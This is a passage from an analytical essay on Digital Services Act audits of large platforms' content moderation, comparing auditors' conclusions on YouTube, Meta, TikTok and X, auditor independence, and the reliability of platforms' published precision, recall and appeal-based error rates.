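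Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's disclosed benchmark was a 24-hour block after seven infringements in a year. Whether seven is sensible depends partly on the moderator's accuracy. The hypothetical moderator removed 1% of harmless posts, so somebody who wrote 1,000 harmless comments a year would lose about ten. If the platform counted each removal as an infringement, it would block a user who had never broken a rule. An auditor who checked only that the block followed the seventh infringement would find that the control worked.

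### No assurance on the algorithms

In the YouTube report, EY declined to give any opinion, conclusion or assurance about how Google designs, runs and monitors its algorithmic systems. It said it had examined only certain aspects of some systems, as far as it needed evidence of compliance. It also wrote that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely enough, and may carry over their programmers' biases and so repeat the same errors.

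One objection is that inconsistency and bias are reasons to test an algorithm. Article 14(4) requires objective enforcement, and where a platform uses AI to enforce its rules, compliance depends largely on how that AI operates. When a positive conclusion on Article 14(4) appears next to a disclaimer about the algorithms, readers cannot easily tell what EY is vouching for.

EY could argue that the disclaimer is narrower than it sounds. It also declined to give an opinion on the effectiveness of Google's internal controls, although it tested many of them. In both cases it used its observations as evidence of compliance with a legal duty, without separately certifying the system. That distinction is normal in assurance work and makes sense for something like an automatic receipt, but it is less convincing for Article 14(4), because an auditor can hardly judge whether enforcement was objective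 without forming a view of the enforcement system.

### Benchmarks that the auditor accepted

EY wrote that its professional standards prohibit it from developing its own criteria. If EY found a platform's definitions insufficient, it could either conclude that the platform had not met the duty or state that EY lacked the criteria to reach a conclusion. But the Delegated Regulation requires the auditor to define the audit criteria. Holznagel calls the criteria in the first audits hollow and thinks the auditors did not want to interpret the DSA.

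YouTube gave itself 7 to 10 days to process a notice and 5 days after the decision to inform the person who sent it. It set a benchmark of 24 to 72 hours for reporting credible, imminent threats to life or safety to the authorities. All three YouTube benchmarks allowed exceptions in special circumstances. Facebook allowed itself 72 hours to decide a complaint. Publishing these figures lets outsiders dispute them, but EY did not explain in its YouTube report why it considered 7 to 10 days "timely", so readers cannot tell whether it would also have accepted 20.

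EY judged one of YouTube's benchmarks more strictly in the second round. The DSA requires very large platforms to publish their terms in the official languages of all the member states where they operate. In 2024, YouTube interpreted this as at least one official language per country. EY gave a conclusion of "positive with comments" and advised YouTube to clarify the wording with the Commission. A year later, EY reached a negative conclusion on the same duty. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), 24 of YouTube's 33 sets of terms were not available in all 24 official EU languages. An auditor can therefore reject a lenient interpretation, although counting missing translations is much easier than deciding whether an AI moderator is objective enough.

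### Similar difficulties, different conclusions

Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They looked at advertising to minors, advertising based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions, and users' control over recommendations, but not at the moderation of ordinary posts. The duties they studied depend on algorithms, as moderation does, and the same firms audited both under the same standard.

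To test YouTube's recommendation settings, EY changed them and compared the recommendations before and after. At Facebook and Instagram, it checked that users could find and change the settings. KPMG wrote that it could not determine whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period, because it lacked the evidence to assess every change to the recommender systems. Auditors would face the same difficulty with an AI moderator that the platform updates often.

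The audits also differed in how they determined whether a user was a minor. EY wrote that it had validated YouTube's classification of minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figure or method. For Meta, it accepted the ages users stated.

Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted it could not verify something, while the other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. They also found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical. The comparison covers only four reports, and EY may have put accuracy figures in confidential annexes. Still, the pattern is a reason not to rank platforms by their audit results, because a candid auditor can make a platform look worse than a less demanding one would.

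KPMG did test one automated moderation system directly, checking that TikTok's system blocks advertisements containing forbidden keywords. A few examples can show a good deal about a fixed keyword list, but they would show much less about an LLM that has to judge whether an advertisement implies something forbidden.

As a remedy, Solarova and colleagues propose algorithmic auditing, in which researchers simulate users, observe how the platform responds and repeat this over weeks or months. They would use it alongside ordinary audits, because simulated users cannot check staffing, documentation or governance. They concede that current simulations are artificial and hard to replicate.

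Auditors also favor procedures when they assess measures against systemic risks. The Oversight Board's *Reasonable proportionate and effective report* (2025) found that both platforms and auditors focus on the process for choosing a measure and struggle to explain why the measure itself is reasonable, proportionate and effective.

### The second round

Platforms published the second round of reports in late November and early December 2025. Across all duties, KPMG found that the share of negative conclusions had fallen from 11% to 6%. On several moderation duties, however, it rose:

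| Duty | Negative, 2024 | Negative, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Informing people of decisions on their notices, Article 16(5) | 15% | 43% |
| Informing users of decisions on their complaints, Article 20(5) | 15% | 24% |
| Giving priority to notices from trusted flaggers, Article 22(1) | 0% | 23% |
| Suspending people who misuse notices or complaints, Article 23(2) | 15% | 25% |
| Deciding suspensions case by case, Article 23(3) | 10% | 19% |
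| Processing notices properly, Article 16(6) | 36% | 14% |
| Giving a statement of reasons, Article 17(1) | 26% | 5% |
| Publishing transparency reports, Article 15(1) | 31% | 22% |

Trusted flaggers are organisations with recognised expertise in reporting illegal content.

KPMG mostly attributes the negative conclusions on complaints to delays and to failures to tell users the outcome and their options for redress. On repeat offenders, the problems included missing warnings, monitoring limited to a few kinds of illegal content, and platforms that could not track offenders. The higher figures therefore do not show that AI moderators made worse decisions, and fixing these problems would not necessarily make a moderator treat the same content consistently across languages.

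Article 14(4) bears most directly on equal treatment. Under it, KPMG reports that every platform enforced its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. KPMG adds that this finding relied mostly on processes and controls covered by other articles, as it had in EY's YouTube audit. Those articles mainly concern notices, explanations and complaints, so auditors have much less reason to examine a decision when a platform removes a post on its own initiative and the user does not complain.

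The percentages also cover few platforms, and the 43% appears to mean nine of 21. Four of the platforms in the second round had not been audited before. Even if all four received negative conclusions on Article 16(5), that would leave five others, compared with about three in the first round, so the newcomers alone probably do not explain the rise.

KPMG's positive, positive-with-comments and negative conclusions add up to 100% in both years, so its overall comparison evidently omits duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. The omission matters most for Facebook and Instagram, for which EY issued no overall opinion because of ongoing Commission investigations. KPMG is itself an auditor and had a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check its count against the published reports.

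Of the other 21 services in KPMG's comparison, 19 received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one. EY found that Google's five services complied with 331 of 352 audited obligations (94%), but gave all five a negative overall opinion. Google objects that such an opinion makes an isolated or already corrected fault look like a general failure. It reports that it had fixed 18 of the 21 problems by the time it published its response.

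That response contains no outstanding recommendations on Articles 14(4), 17, 20 or 23 for any of the five services. It omits problems that Google fixed before the audit ended, so EY may have found problems that it does not list.

A regulator may still find fault with a platform after a clean audit. Meta emphasised that its first audit contained no "adverse" conclusions, which are more serious than partly negative ones. In October 2025, the Commission accused Facebook and Instagram of lacking an easy way for users to flag illegal content, according to The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025). The finding was preliminary, and Meta could still contest it.

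KPMG notes that the second-round reports focused more on the effects of AI in systemic risk assessments, but it describes no test of an LLM moderator. In its 2024 account of the YouTube system, EY does not specify whether the system was a trained classifier or an LLM. If the audit periods stay the same, the third round will run to mid-2026 and include the months after Meta announced its wider use of AI enforcement. If the platforms follow the previous year's timetable, they will publish those reports in late November and early December 2026.

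## X's two audits and the change of auditor

Two firms have audited the social network X under the DSA. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) covers the year to 23 August 2024 and contains nine negative conclusions. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the following ten months and contains none. X may have fixed some problems between the audits, but the firms also differed in what they checked and what they were willing to judge.

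### What FTI found

FTI was one of two smaller firms in the first round, according to Tech Policy Press. The other, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. FTI's team included former regulators and a machine-learning specialist. It followed the standards of ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, while the accounting firms used ISAE 3000.

Its most important finding for AI moderation concerns Article 14(4), which requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. FTI found that X's policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa allowed exemptions and escalations for certain accounts that broke the rules, including those with more than 25,000 followers and those with a gold or grey badge, which X gives to organisations and governments. If a mayor with 30,000 followers had written the town-hall post, a specialist might have considered its context, while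 the same post from an ordinary user would have gone through the standard process.

Prominent accounts got a specialist's review, which is better than the review ordinary users got. X could defend this extra care because wrongly blocking a newspaper affects many readers. FTI saw no controls that would keep the outcomes consistent and recommended enforcement processes that apply to all accounts. It also criticised X for detecting few violations automatically.

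FTI still reached a "positive with comments" conclusion on Article 14(4), which means that X complied. That is hard to reconcile with FTI's statement on the same page that it had seen "insufficient evidence of objectivity". FTI's evidence came from written answers, internal documents, public web pages and interviews, and it gave no figure for how often a large following changed a decision. The finding therefore shows that X's rules allowed unequal treatment, but not how common this was.

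FTI reached no conclusion on whether X handled notices of illegal content in a timely, diligent and objective manner, because it could not gather enough evidence. It also reported that it collected less evidence in some areas because X regarded information as commercially or legally privileged, although the Delegated Regulation entitles auditors to all necessary data. FTI reached negative conclusions on X's transparency reports because X had published no error rates for its automated moderation and had not broken down accuracy by language.

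### Tests that readers can check

Article 14(1) requires platforms to explain their moderation in clear language. FTI applied eight readability formulas to X's 2,745-word terms of service for EU users and reported each score alongside a target. The terms scored 13.7 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the American school grade a reader needs. That score corresponds roughly to the first year of university, and the target was below 10. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher is easier, the terms scored 38.6 against a target of more than 60.

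The terms scored 6.1 on the Dale-Chall formula, which takes into account how many words are unfamiliar to schoolchildren. This was well within the target of below 8. FTI took the score to mean that a child of 12 or 13 could understand the terms, yet it also judged them not readable enough for a material number of users. Because FTI published the numbers, readers can see this tension and decide which measure to trust. Holznagel praises the audit for being open about its benchmark.

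FTI also tried out parts of the site. X had said that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI found that it worked worldwide. FTI's staff also went through the help pages and found that some users had to click "contact us" twice to reach the right form. These tests take little effort, and anyone can repeat them. But for Article 14(4), FTI described no comparable test in which it submitted posts or decided past cases again.

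The report has other weaknesses. Under the heading for audit criteria and materiality thresholds, FTI set no threshold and repeated the same list of information sources for one duty after another. The report's table of conclusions prints the text of Article 16(4) twice, once with a negative conclusion and once with a positive one. Holznagel considers the audit more ambitious than those of the big accounting firms, but notes that FTI may have found more problems partly because X complied less.

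### X rejects the recommendations and changes auditor

FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement*, FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks, and had not produced the separate assessment of data-related risks it claimed to have.

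One of the disputed measures was a moderation policy called "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but limits how widely they spread. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI wanted X to assess whether it could also increase risk, since a harmful post that stays up can still do harm. FTI also found that X did not measure how well its safeguards worked, so an auditor had little data with which to judge them.

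X responded to FTI's report of 27 August 2024 in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, the company refused to implement the recommendations on systemic risk because the Commission was still investigating, the scope of the duties was uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

X was allowed to refuse recommendations if it gave reasons, but Albert calls its justification a weak excuse. The justification is weakest for the recommendation to measure whether safeguards work, because X would need those measurements under almost any interpretation the Commission might adopt. X had a better case for waiting to rebuild a system that the Commission might soon order it to rebuild differently.

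X then hired BDO. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. BDO agreed its terms with X on 26 March 2025, seven months into a ten-month audit period. FTI had also started almost seven months into its own audit period, so both firms had to rely on X's records for most of the time they audited.

### How BDO reached its conclusions

BDO counted 75 applicable requirements. It withheld conclusions on ten that the Commission was investigating. For another 14, it found no cases to test, so it assessed only the design of X's processes. It gave the remaining 51 a conclusion of "positive" or "positive with comments". In the detailed pages, BDO gave a plain "positive" to every duty it tested in practice and "positive with comments" only to duties with no cases to test.

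BDO's overall opinion was nevertheless "negative". BDO explained that it would have been "positive with comments" without the ten withheld conclusions. Yet an overall opinion is negative when the auditor reaches a negative conclusion, and BDO had reached none. Anyone who compares only the two audits' overall opinions, both negative, may assume that the firms agreed.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
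|---|---|---|
| Explaining moderation in the terms, Article 14(1) | Positive with comments | Positive |
| Enforcing rules objectively, Article 14(4) | Positive with comments | Positive |
| Publishing transparency reports, Article 15(1) | Negative | Positive |
| Processing notices properly, Article 16(6) | No conclusion, too little evidence | Withheld, investigation |
| Handling complaints fairly, Article 20(4) | Positive with comments | Positive |
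| Analysing what influences systemic risks, Article 34(2) | Negative | Withheld, investigation |
| Reducing systemic risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | Withheld, investigation |
| Reporting accuracy by language, Article 42(2) | Negative | Positive |

For Article 14(4), BDO used X's own definition of a "diligent, objective, and proportionate manner", which was "Performed in accordance with X's policies." The unequal treatment that FTI criticised was part of X's policy, so X would count as objective under this definition when it applied that policy. BDO asked X about its enforcement, read the public rules and terms, and reached a positive conclusion. It described no check of individual decisions and did not mention FTI's finding.

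BDO wrote that X had "partially complied" with Article 14(1), yet reached a positive conclusion and made no recommendation. This may be a drafting error, but BDO does not explain the discrepancy in its report.

A duty is also hard to audit when the company reports no cases under it. For Article 23(1), on suspending repeat offenders, BDO found that X had suspended no one in ten months, confirmed that X had a policy and concluded "positive with comments". On a network of X's size, the lack of suspensions could mean that the company was not following its policy. An auditor could have looked for accounts with repeated violations and checked what X had done about them.

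### Methods without sample sizes

BDO's methods appendix is titled "Test Procedures and Sampling Methodology" but gives no sample size or method of selecting cases. It lists inquiry, observation and inspection as its techniques for testing controls, but not re-performance.

The appendix refers readers to the pages on individual duties for details, but many descriptions of what BDO inspected are blacked out in the public version of those pages. As a result, it is often unclear whether BDO looked at one case or many. If X mishandled one complaint in five, a single randomly chosen complaint would show no error 80% of the time, but 25 randomly chosen complaints would all show no error only about 0.4% of the time. BDO also wrote for each duty that it had applied no materiality threshold, so readers cannot tell how many errors would have led to a negative conclusion.

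The appendix describes substantive tests as well as tests of controls, and states that the substantive tests focus on whether transparency reports are accurate and complete. But for Article 15(1), BDO listed only checks that the published report contained the required kinds of information. It did not describe comparing any figure with X's underlying records, a check EY had done for YouTube. The list also leaves out error rates, whose omission was one reason for FTI's negative conclusion. For Article 42(2), BDO confirmed that X had published accuracy indicators for each official language, so X may have filled that gap, but this check did not establish whether the indicators were correct.

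The check on hate speech was even more limited. On 20 January 2025, X joined the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech, which has its own monitoring. For the period from then until the end of June, BDO's criterion was that performance indicators and other information on hate speech moderation should exist. BDO reached a positive conclusion after inspecting the code and noting that these were documented for X, and wrote "Not applicable" under the heading for the results of its procedures.

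BDO could have reached the same conclusion even if the indicators had shown that X missed most hate speech. To judge performance, it would have needed at least the indicators' values and a target, and preferably a sample of posts labelled by independent experts. Documents that establish X's rule against hate speech and its way of counting violations cannot show whether an AI moderator recognises a slur in Hungarian or removes a post in which a victim quotes it.

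### Why auditors withhold conclusions

The ten withheld requirements included some of those closest to moderation decisions, such as Article 16(6) on notices and Article 35(1) on reducing systemic risks. BDO reasoned that the Commission's proceedings indicated possible breaches, but that it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons and criteria behind them to identify all the relevant risks or design adequate tests.

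EY had made a similar argument about Facebook in the first round, warning that the investigations might reveal "potentially significant contrary evidence". Holznagel counts 14 provisions that EY left out for this reason, including parts of the rules on notices, statements of reasons and complaints. KPMG left out six for TikTok.

The firms were following shared industry advice. Albert reports that the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors in a position paper that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating. The official reason was that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert sees liability as a second, unstated reason, because an auditor whose conclusion later contradicts the Commission's findings could face legal or professional challenges.

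Both concerns have merit. An auditor has to reach reasonable assurance, and it is difficult to be highly confident that a platform complies when a regulator with stronger powers suspects otherwise. FTI's audit was also positive about researchers' access to public data, but the Commission later fined X, in December 2025, partly for breaching that duty.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that auditors should not stop work because someone else might later know better. He argues that confidentiality would justify redacting the public report but not skipping the audit, and that EY could not blame a lack of cooperation because it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel also considers the privilege against self-incrimination, which the auditors had not invoked. He thinks it could at most protect against penalties, and that companies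 have only limited protection of this kind.

Article 37(5) gives the auditors some support. It requires an explanation when an auditor was "unable to audit certain specific elements", so the law allows for some missing conclusions. The dispute is about whether an investigation makes an auditor unable to audit. FTI's audit suggests that it does not, because FTI examined X's systemic risk duties while the Commission was investigating them and documented specific failures.

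The argument about unseen evidence would also justify withholding conclusions in every audit, because an auditor can never rule out that a regulator, journalist or former employee knows something important. Outside indications of a breach can oblige an auditor to run tests, so an auditor who withholds conclusions because of such indications is using a reason for more testing to justify doing less.

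Albert adds that if auditors waited until all appeals were over, a duty could go without an audit conclusion for years. As a partial solution, BDO could have tested a sample of notices, published the results and explained that it was leaving the legal conclusion open. The Commission would then have had new evidence, and BDO would have taken less risk.

### Does choosing an auditor undermine independence?

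Albert says X's move raises the question of "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the companies they are supposed to examine. FTI had issued unwelcome conclusions, and X replaced it with BDO, one of the group of auditors whose position was to withhold such conclusions. Albert also notes that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X or the DSA.

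The sequence is suspicious, but it does not prove why X changed firms. Price or a wish for a more conventional audit could also have contributed, and the DSA does not require a platform to keep its auditor. The fact that 17 services kept theirs is not reassuring in itself, because a platform has no reason to leave a lenient auditor.

Auditors have an incentive to be lenient, whatever X intended by changing firms. The rules prohibit fees that depend on an audit's result, but a platform can still consider that result when it chooses the next year's auditor. Other auditors can see that the firm with the most critical conclusions on systemic risk lost X as a client after one year.

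A new auditor could at least draw attention to what happened to the previous auditor's recommendations. BDO had to check whether X had complied with Article 37(6), which covers a platform's response to an audit. It found that X's implementation report set out measures for any non-compliance, and concluded that X had complied. That may be legally correct, but BDO did not mention that X had refused recommendations from the earlier audit.

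Albert notes that other EU audit regimes require auditor rotation. This prevents auditors from growing too close to a client, but it would not have helped here, because X changed auditors. A fixed term of several years, with early dismissal only for serious reasons, would address the problem more directly, though it would also tie a platform to a poor auditor for longer.

Public assignment would go further. If the Commission or a Digital Services Coordinator chose the auditor, a firm could criticise a platform without risking its next contract. But few firms have the necessary expertise, and platforms might see the auditor as part of the authority investigating them. Public assignment would probably also require a change in the law, since the current rules assume that the platform hires its auditor.

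Platforms could still pay for the audits through a common fund. Very large platforms already pay the Commission a yearly supervisory fee under the DSA, and a similar charge could finance audits. A public body could then set a budget large enough for thousands of expert labels. But if each platform still chose its auditor, the auditor would still have an incentive to please the platform, even with a common fund.

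Even an auditor who was assigned and publicly paid could follow the European Contact Group's position and withhold the same ten conclusions. To prevent that, the Commission would have to clarify whether an investigation excuses an auditor from reaching a conclusion. It had not formally done so when Albert assessed the second round.

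## Error rates that platforms publish about their own moderation

The DSA creates two public records of moderation, both based on data that platforms supply. Transparency reports give totals and error rates for a whole platform, while the DSA Transparency Database holds a short entry for each decision. Anyone can therefore look up accuracy figures like those that BDO did not check at X. Some of the published error rates are informative, but others mean almost nothing, and readers may need some arithmetic to tell which are which.

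### What the two records contain

Very large platforms publish a transparency report every six months. It covers orders from authorities, notices, the platform's own removals, users' complaints and the number of human moderators. It must also include the error rates for automated moderation and the accuracy figures by language that FTI had found missing at X.

The Transparency Database opened in September 2023. When a platform owes a user a statement of reasons, it must also send the database a version without personal data "without undue delay". Each entry records the type of restriction, the grounds for it, and whether automation found the content or decided the case. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected 630 million entries that eight platforms submitted in the second half of 2025. The database suits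 research on broad patterns. For example, *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) used 439 million entries to study automation and the countries in which decisions applied.

Nobody can calculate an error rate or a flip rate from the database, because its entries omit the content and posts that are left up have no entry. If a platform removed the town-hall post, the entry might show that it had applied its rule on violence and used automation, but it would not include the words, the photo or the story about the swimming pool. If an AI moderator removed one user's post and kept an identical one by somebody else, the database would record only the removal and would not show the unequal treatment.

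### The common template

Platforms used to choose their own format for transparency reports, often PDF. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced this with a machine-readable template. Very large platforms first had to use it for reports covering July to December 2025, due by the end of February 2026. The European Commission aligned the database's categories with the template from 1 July 2025.

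For automated moderation, a platform must now report accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were right) and recall (the share of violations it caught). It must give each moderation system its own row, justify its choice of indicators and describe how it calculated them. Where possible, it should also describe how error rates differ between groups, such as demographic categories. A separate field covers how much violating content users saw, for example as a percentage of all views.

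The regulation does not prescribe how to draw the sample, how large it should be or who should label it. It also calls for precision and recall "for automatically removed content", but a platform cannot measure recall by sampling only its removals, because the violations it missed are still on the site.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

Before the template, Meta's accuracy indicator was an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated removals and other restrictions that it later reversed. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) puts this rate at 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. Meta concedes that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored", but considers the rate a rough guide.

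An error rate based on successful appeals can be a very rough estimate of how often a platform wrongly removes posts. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, users appeal 5,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 2,000. The published error rate would be 2%. If a tenth of the other 95,000 removals were also wrong, there would be 9,500 more errors, and the true rate would be 11.5%. The platform could lower the published rate by hiding the appeal button. With only 1,000 appeals and the same success rate, it would reverse 400 removals and report an error rate of 0.4%, although the number of wrongful removals would be the same.

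Meta's figures for unpaid posts on Facebook in the EU show how much users' willingness to appeal varies. The figures include both human and automated removals, and some complaints concern posts that Meta removed before the reporting period began.

| Rule | Posts removed | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that succeeded | Posts restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0% |
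| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6% |
| All rules | 23,800,120 | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3% |

Meta enforced its cybersecurity and hateful conduct rules equally well as measured by restored posts, but hardly anyone appealed a cybersecurity removal, and those who did nearly always won. The appeals data do not show whether only people with very strong cases appealed or whether a large share of the 1.5 million uncontested removals were also wrong.

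The same caution applies to comparisons between languages. Meta's overturn rate for automated decisions on Facebook posts ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. The automated system may well be less accurate in Maltese, but Maltese speakers may also complain more often, or the reviewers of Maltese posts may restore them more readily. All 24 language rates are higher than the overall rate of 4.1%, presumably because that rate also covers Instagram and other kinds of enforcement.

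Complaints are even less informative about violations that stay up. Users complained 1.94 million times that Meta had left up a Facebook post they reported, and Meta removed content in about 10% of those cases. Meta therefore misses some violations even after a user reports them, but the figures exclude posts that nobody reported.

### The first harmonised figures

Precision and recall should avoid these problems if platforms measure them on suitable samples. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures platforms reported for the second half of 2025. The last column below follows from the other three, assuming each platform calculated those three from a single sample.

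| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
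| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

The calculation works as follows. For each violation in the sample, a moderator misses on average 1 − recall, and wrongly removes recall × (1 − precision) / precision harmless posts. Adding the two gives the number of errors per violation. Since 1 − accuracy is the number of errors per post, dividing it by the errors per violation gives the share of violations:

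share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

Facebook's figures are consistent with a sample of ordinary posts. Violations are rare in such a sample, so Facebook could round its accuracy up to 100% even though its automation missed 48% of them.

TikTok's figures imply that 96% of the sample broke the rules, so it cannot have been a random sample of videos. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions. These are exactly the recall and precision in TikTok's file, so TikTok's "recall" seems to be the share of violations handled by automation alone, out of those TikTok dealt with at all. A violation that neither the software nor a person noticed would not lower it. Facebook was probably measuring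 something harder, which may explain why its 52% is so far below TikTok's 93.8%.

YouTube reported that its automation caught about one in 700 violations in user content. The automation's accuracy was 98.9%, the same score that a moderator that removed nothing would have received on the same sample. YouTube also reported nearly 30 million removals and other measures against user content on its own initiative, so the low catch rate probably reflects an unusual definition rather than an ineffective system.

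Snapchat's three figures are inconsistent. A precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least 89%, but Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged results from different systems or countries. The numbers are of little use to readers who don't know how Snapchat combined the results.

The breakdown by language was also patchy. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. Country figures are a weak substitute because a figure for Belgium, for example, combines Dutch, French and German, and a moderator could be bad at only one of them.

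### Meta's samples of removed posts

Meta also publishes a precision estimate for its moderation worldwide, including decisions by human reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) was the first to include this estimate, and put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

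To measure precision, people label samples of enforcement actions as right or wrong, and Meta calculates a 95% confidence range. Two people may label the same item, with a third breaking ties. Meta acknowledges that the labellers make mistakes and that the samples do not yet cover every kind of enforcement. This is still a much better method than counting appeals, because a wrongful removal can enter the sample whether or not the user complained. By this method, roughly one removal in ten was wrong, compared with an overturn rate of 4.1%, although the two figures differ in period, region and the kinds of decisions they cover.

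Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the company estimates the number of wrongful removals from its precision, the share of removals that are correct. At 91% precision, ten million removals would include 900,000 mistakes. Meta prefers to stress that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

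Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals during "a very brief period" in late 2025. It said its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent, but did not give the dates or the number of users affected.

For posts that stay up, which precision does not cover, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement, but it had announced in March that its next reports would also reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. If similar models remove posts and label the sample used to estimate prevalence, they may miss the same violations both times, and prevalence will appear to fall. To rule this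 out, Meta could have people label part of each sample without seeing the model's answer.

### Do the two records match?

Since platforms report the same moderation twice, outsiders can compare the two accounts. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, proposed doing this systematically. One would filter the database by date, category and type of content, count the entries and compare the result with the total in the transparency report. The template made the comparison much easier to automate, and Trujillo and colleagues carried it out for all eight platforms. For measures that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, the counts should be the same:

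| Platform | Transparency Database | Transparency report |
|---|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | none | 20.87 million |

For the two Meta platforms, the reported and database counts were within about 7% of each other, while YouTube reported about 175 times as many measures against user content as the database contains. Snapchat reported 2,961 measures that followed a notice of illegal content, but the database contains 1,755,538.

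The records also conflict on automation, which matters more for testing AI moderators. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, which the researchers consider implausible because X made practically all those decisions on the day the content appeared. X's entries also reached the database after a median delay of 31 days. Yet the researchers rated X's transparency report among the best of the eight, and they suspect that separate teams prepare the two records.

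Many mismatches may come from confusion rather than concealment. Tessa and colleagues mention that Snapchat logged notices from "trusted flaggers" before the EU had created any, apparently because it ran its own programme under that name. But an examiner cannot compare automated with human decisions using entries that mislabel them, whatever the reason.

A perfect match would show only that a platform's accounts of its moderation were consistent, not that they were true. Tessa and colleagues therefore propose also comparing the database with the platform's internal data, which regulators and vetted researchers can request. AI would classify the moderated content and reconstruct what each entry should have contained. This would catch missing entries, but the AI would make its own mistakes, so people would still have to label at least a sample.

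On 2 December 2026, the Commission discussed both records with very large platforms and national coordinators. According to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, they covered the format of the reports, category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the two records. The participants promised to cooperate and to publish the most accurate data possible, but the Commission announced no changes to the template. Trujillo and colleagues had suggested clearer definitions of automated moderation and an automatic check of every file before publication, which could have rejected Snapchat's impossible figures.

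### Should platforms have to publish precision and recall?

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on trust and safety at the design company Canva, argues that platforms should be required to publish error rates. Davy distinguishes operational metrics from evaluation metrics. Operational metrics, such as removals and appeals, count what a system did. Evaluation metrics, such as precision and recall, also require a person to judge whether the system's decisions were correct.

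In late 2024, Meta's enforcement actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Users might have posted more of this content, or Meta might have become better at finding it or started removing harmless posts. The number of appeals stayed level while the number of successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some removals were wrong. But Davy could not tell how many without a precision estimate.

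Davy links the two metrics to the rights the DSA protects. Low precision means a platform is restricting lawful expression, and low recall means it is exposing users to harm. *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* reaches a similar conclusion from the purpose of the law and argues that "accuracy" in the DSA should mean precision and recall.

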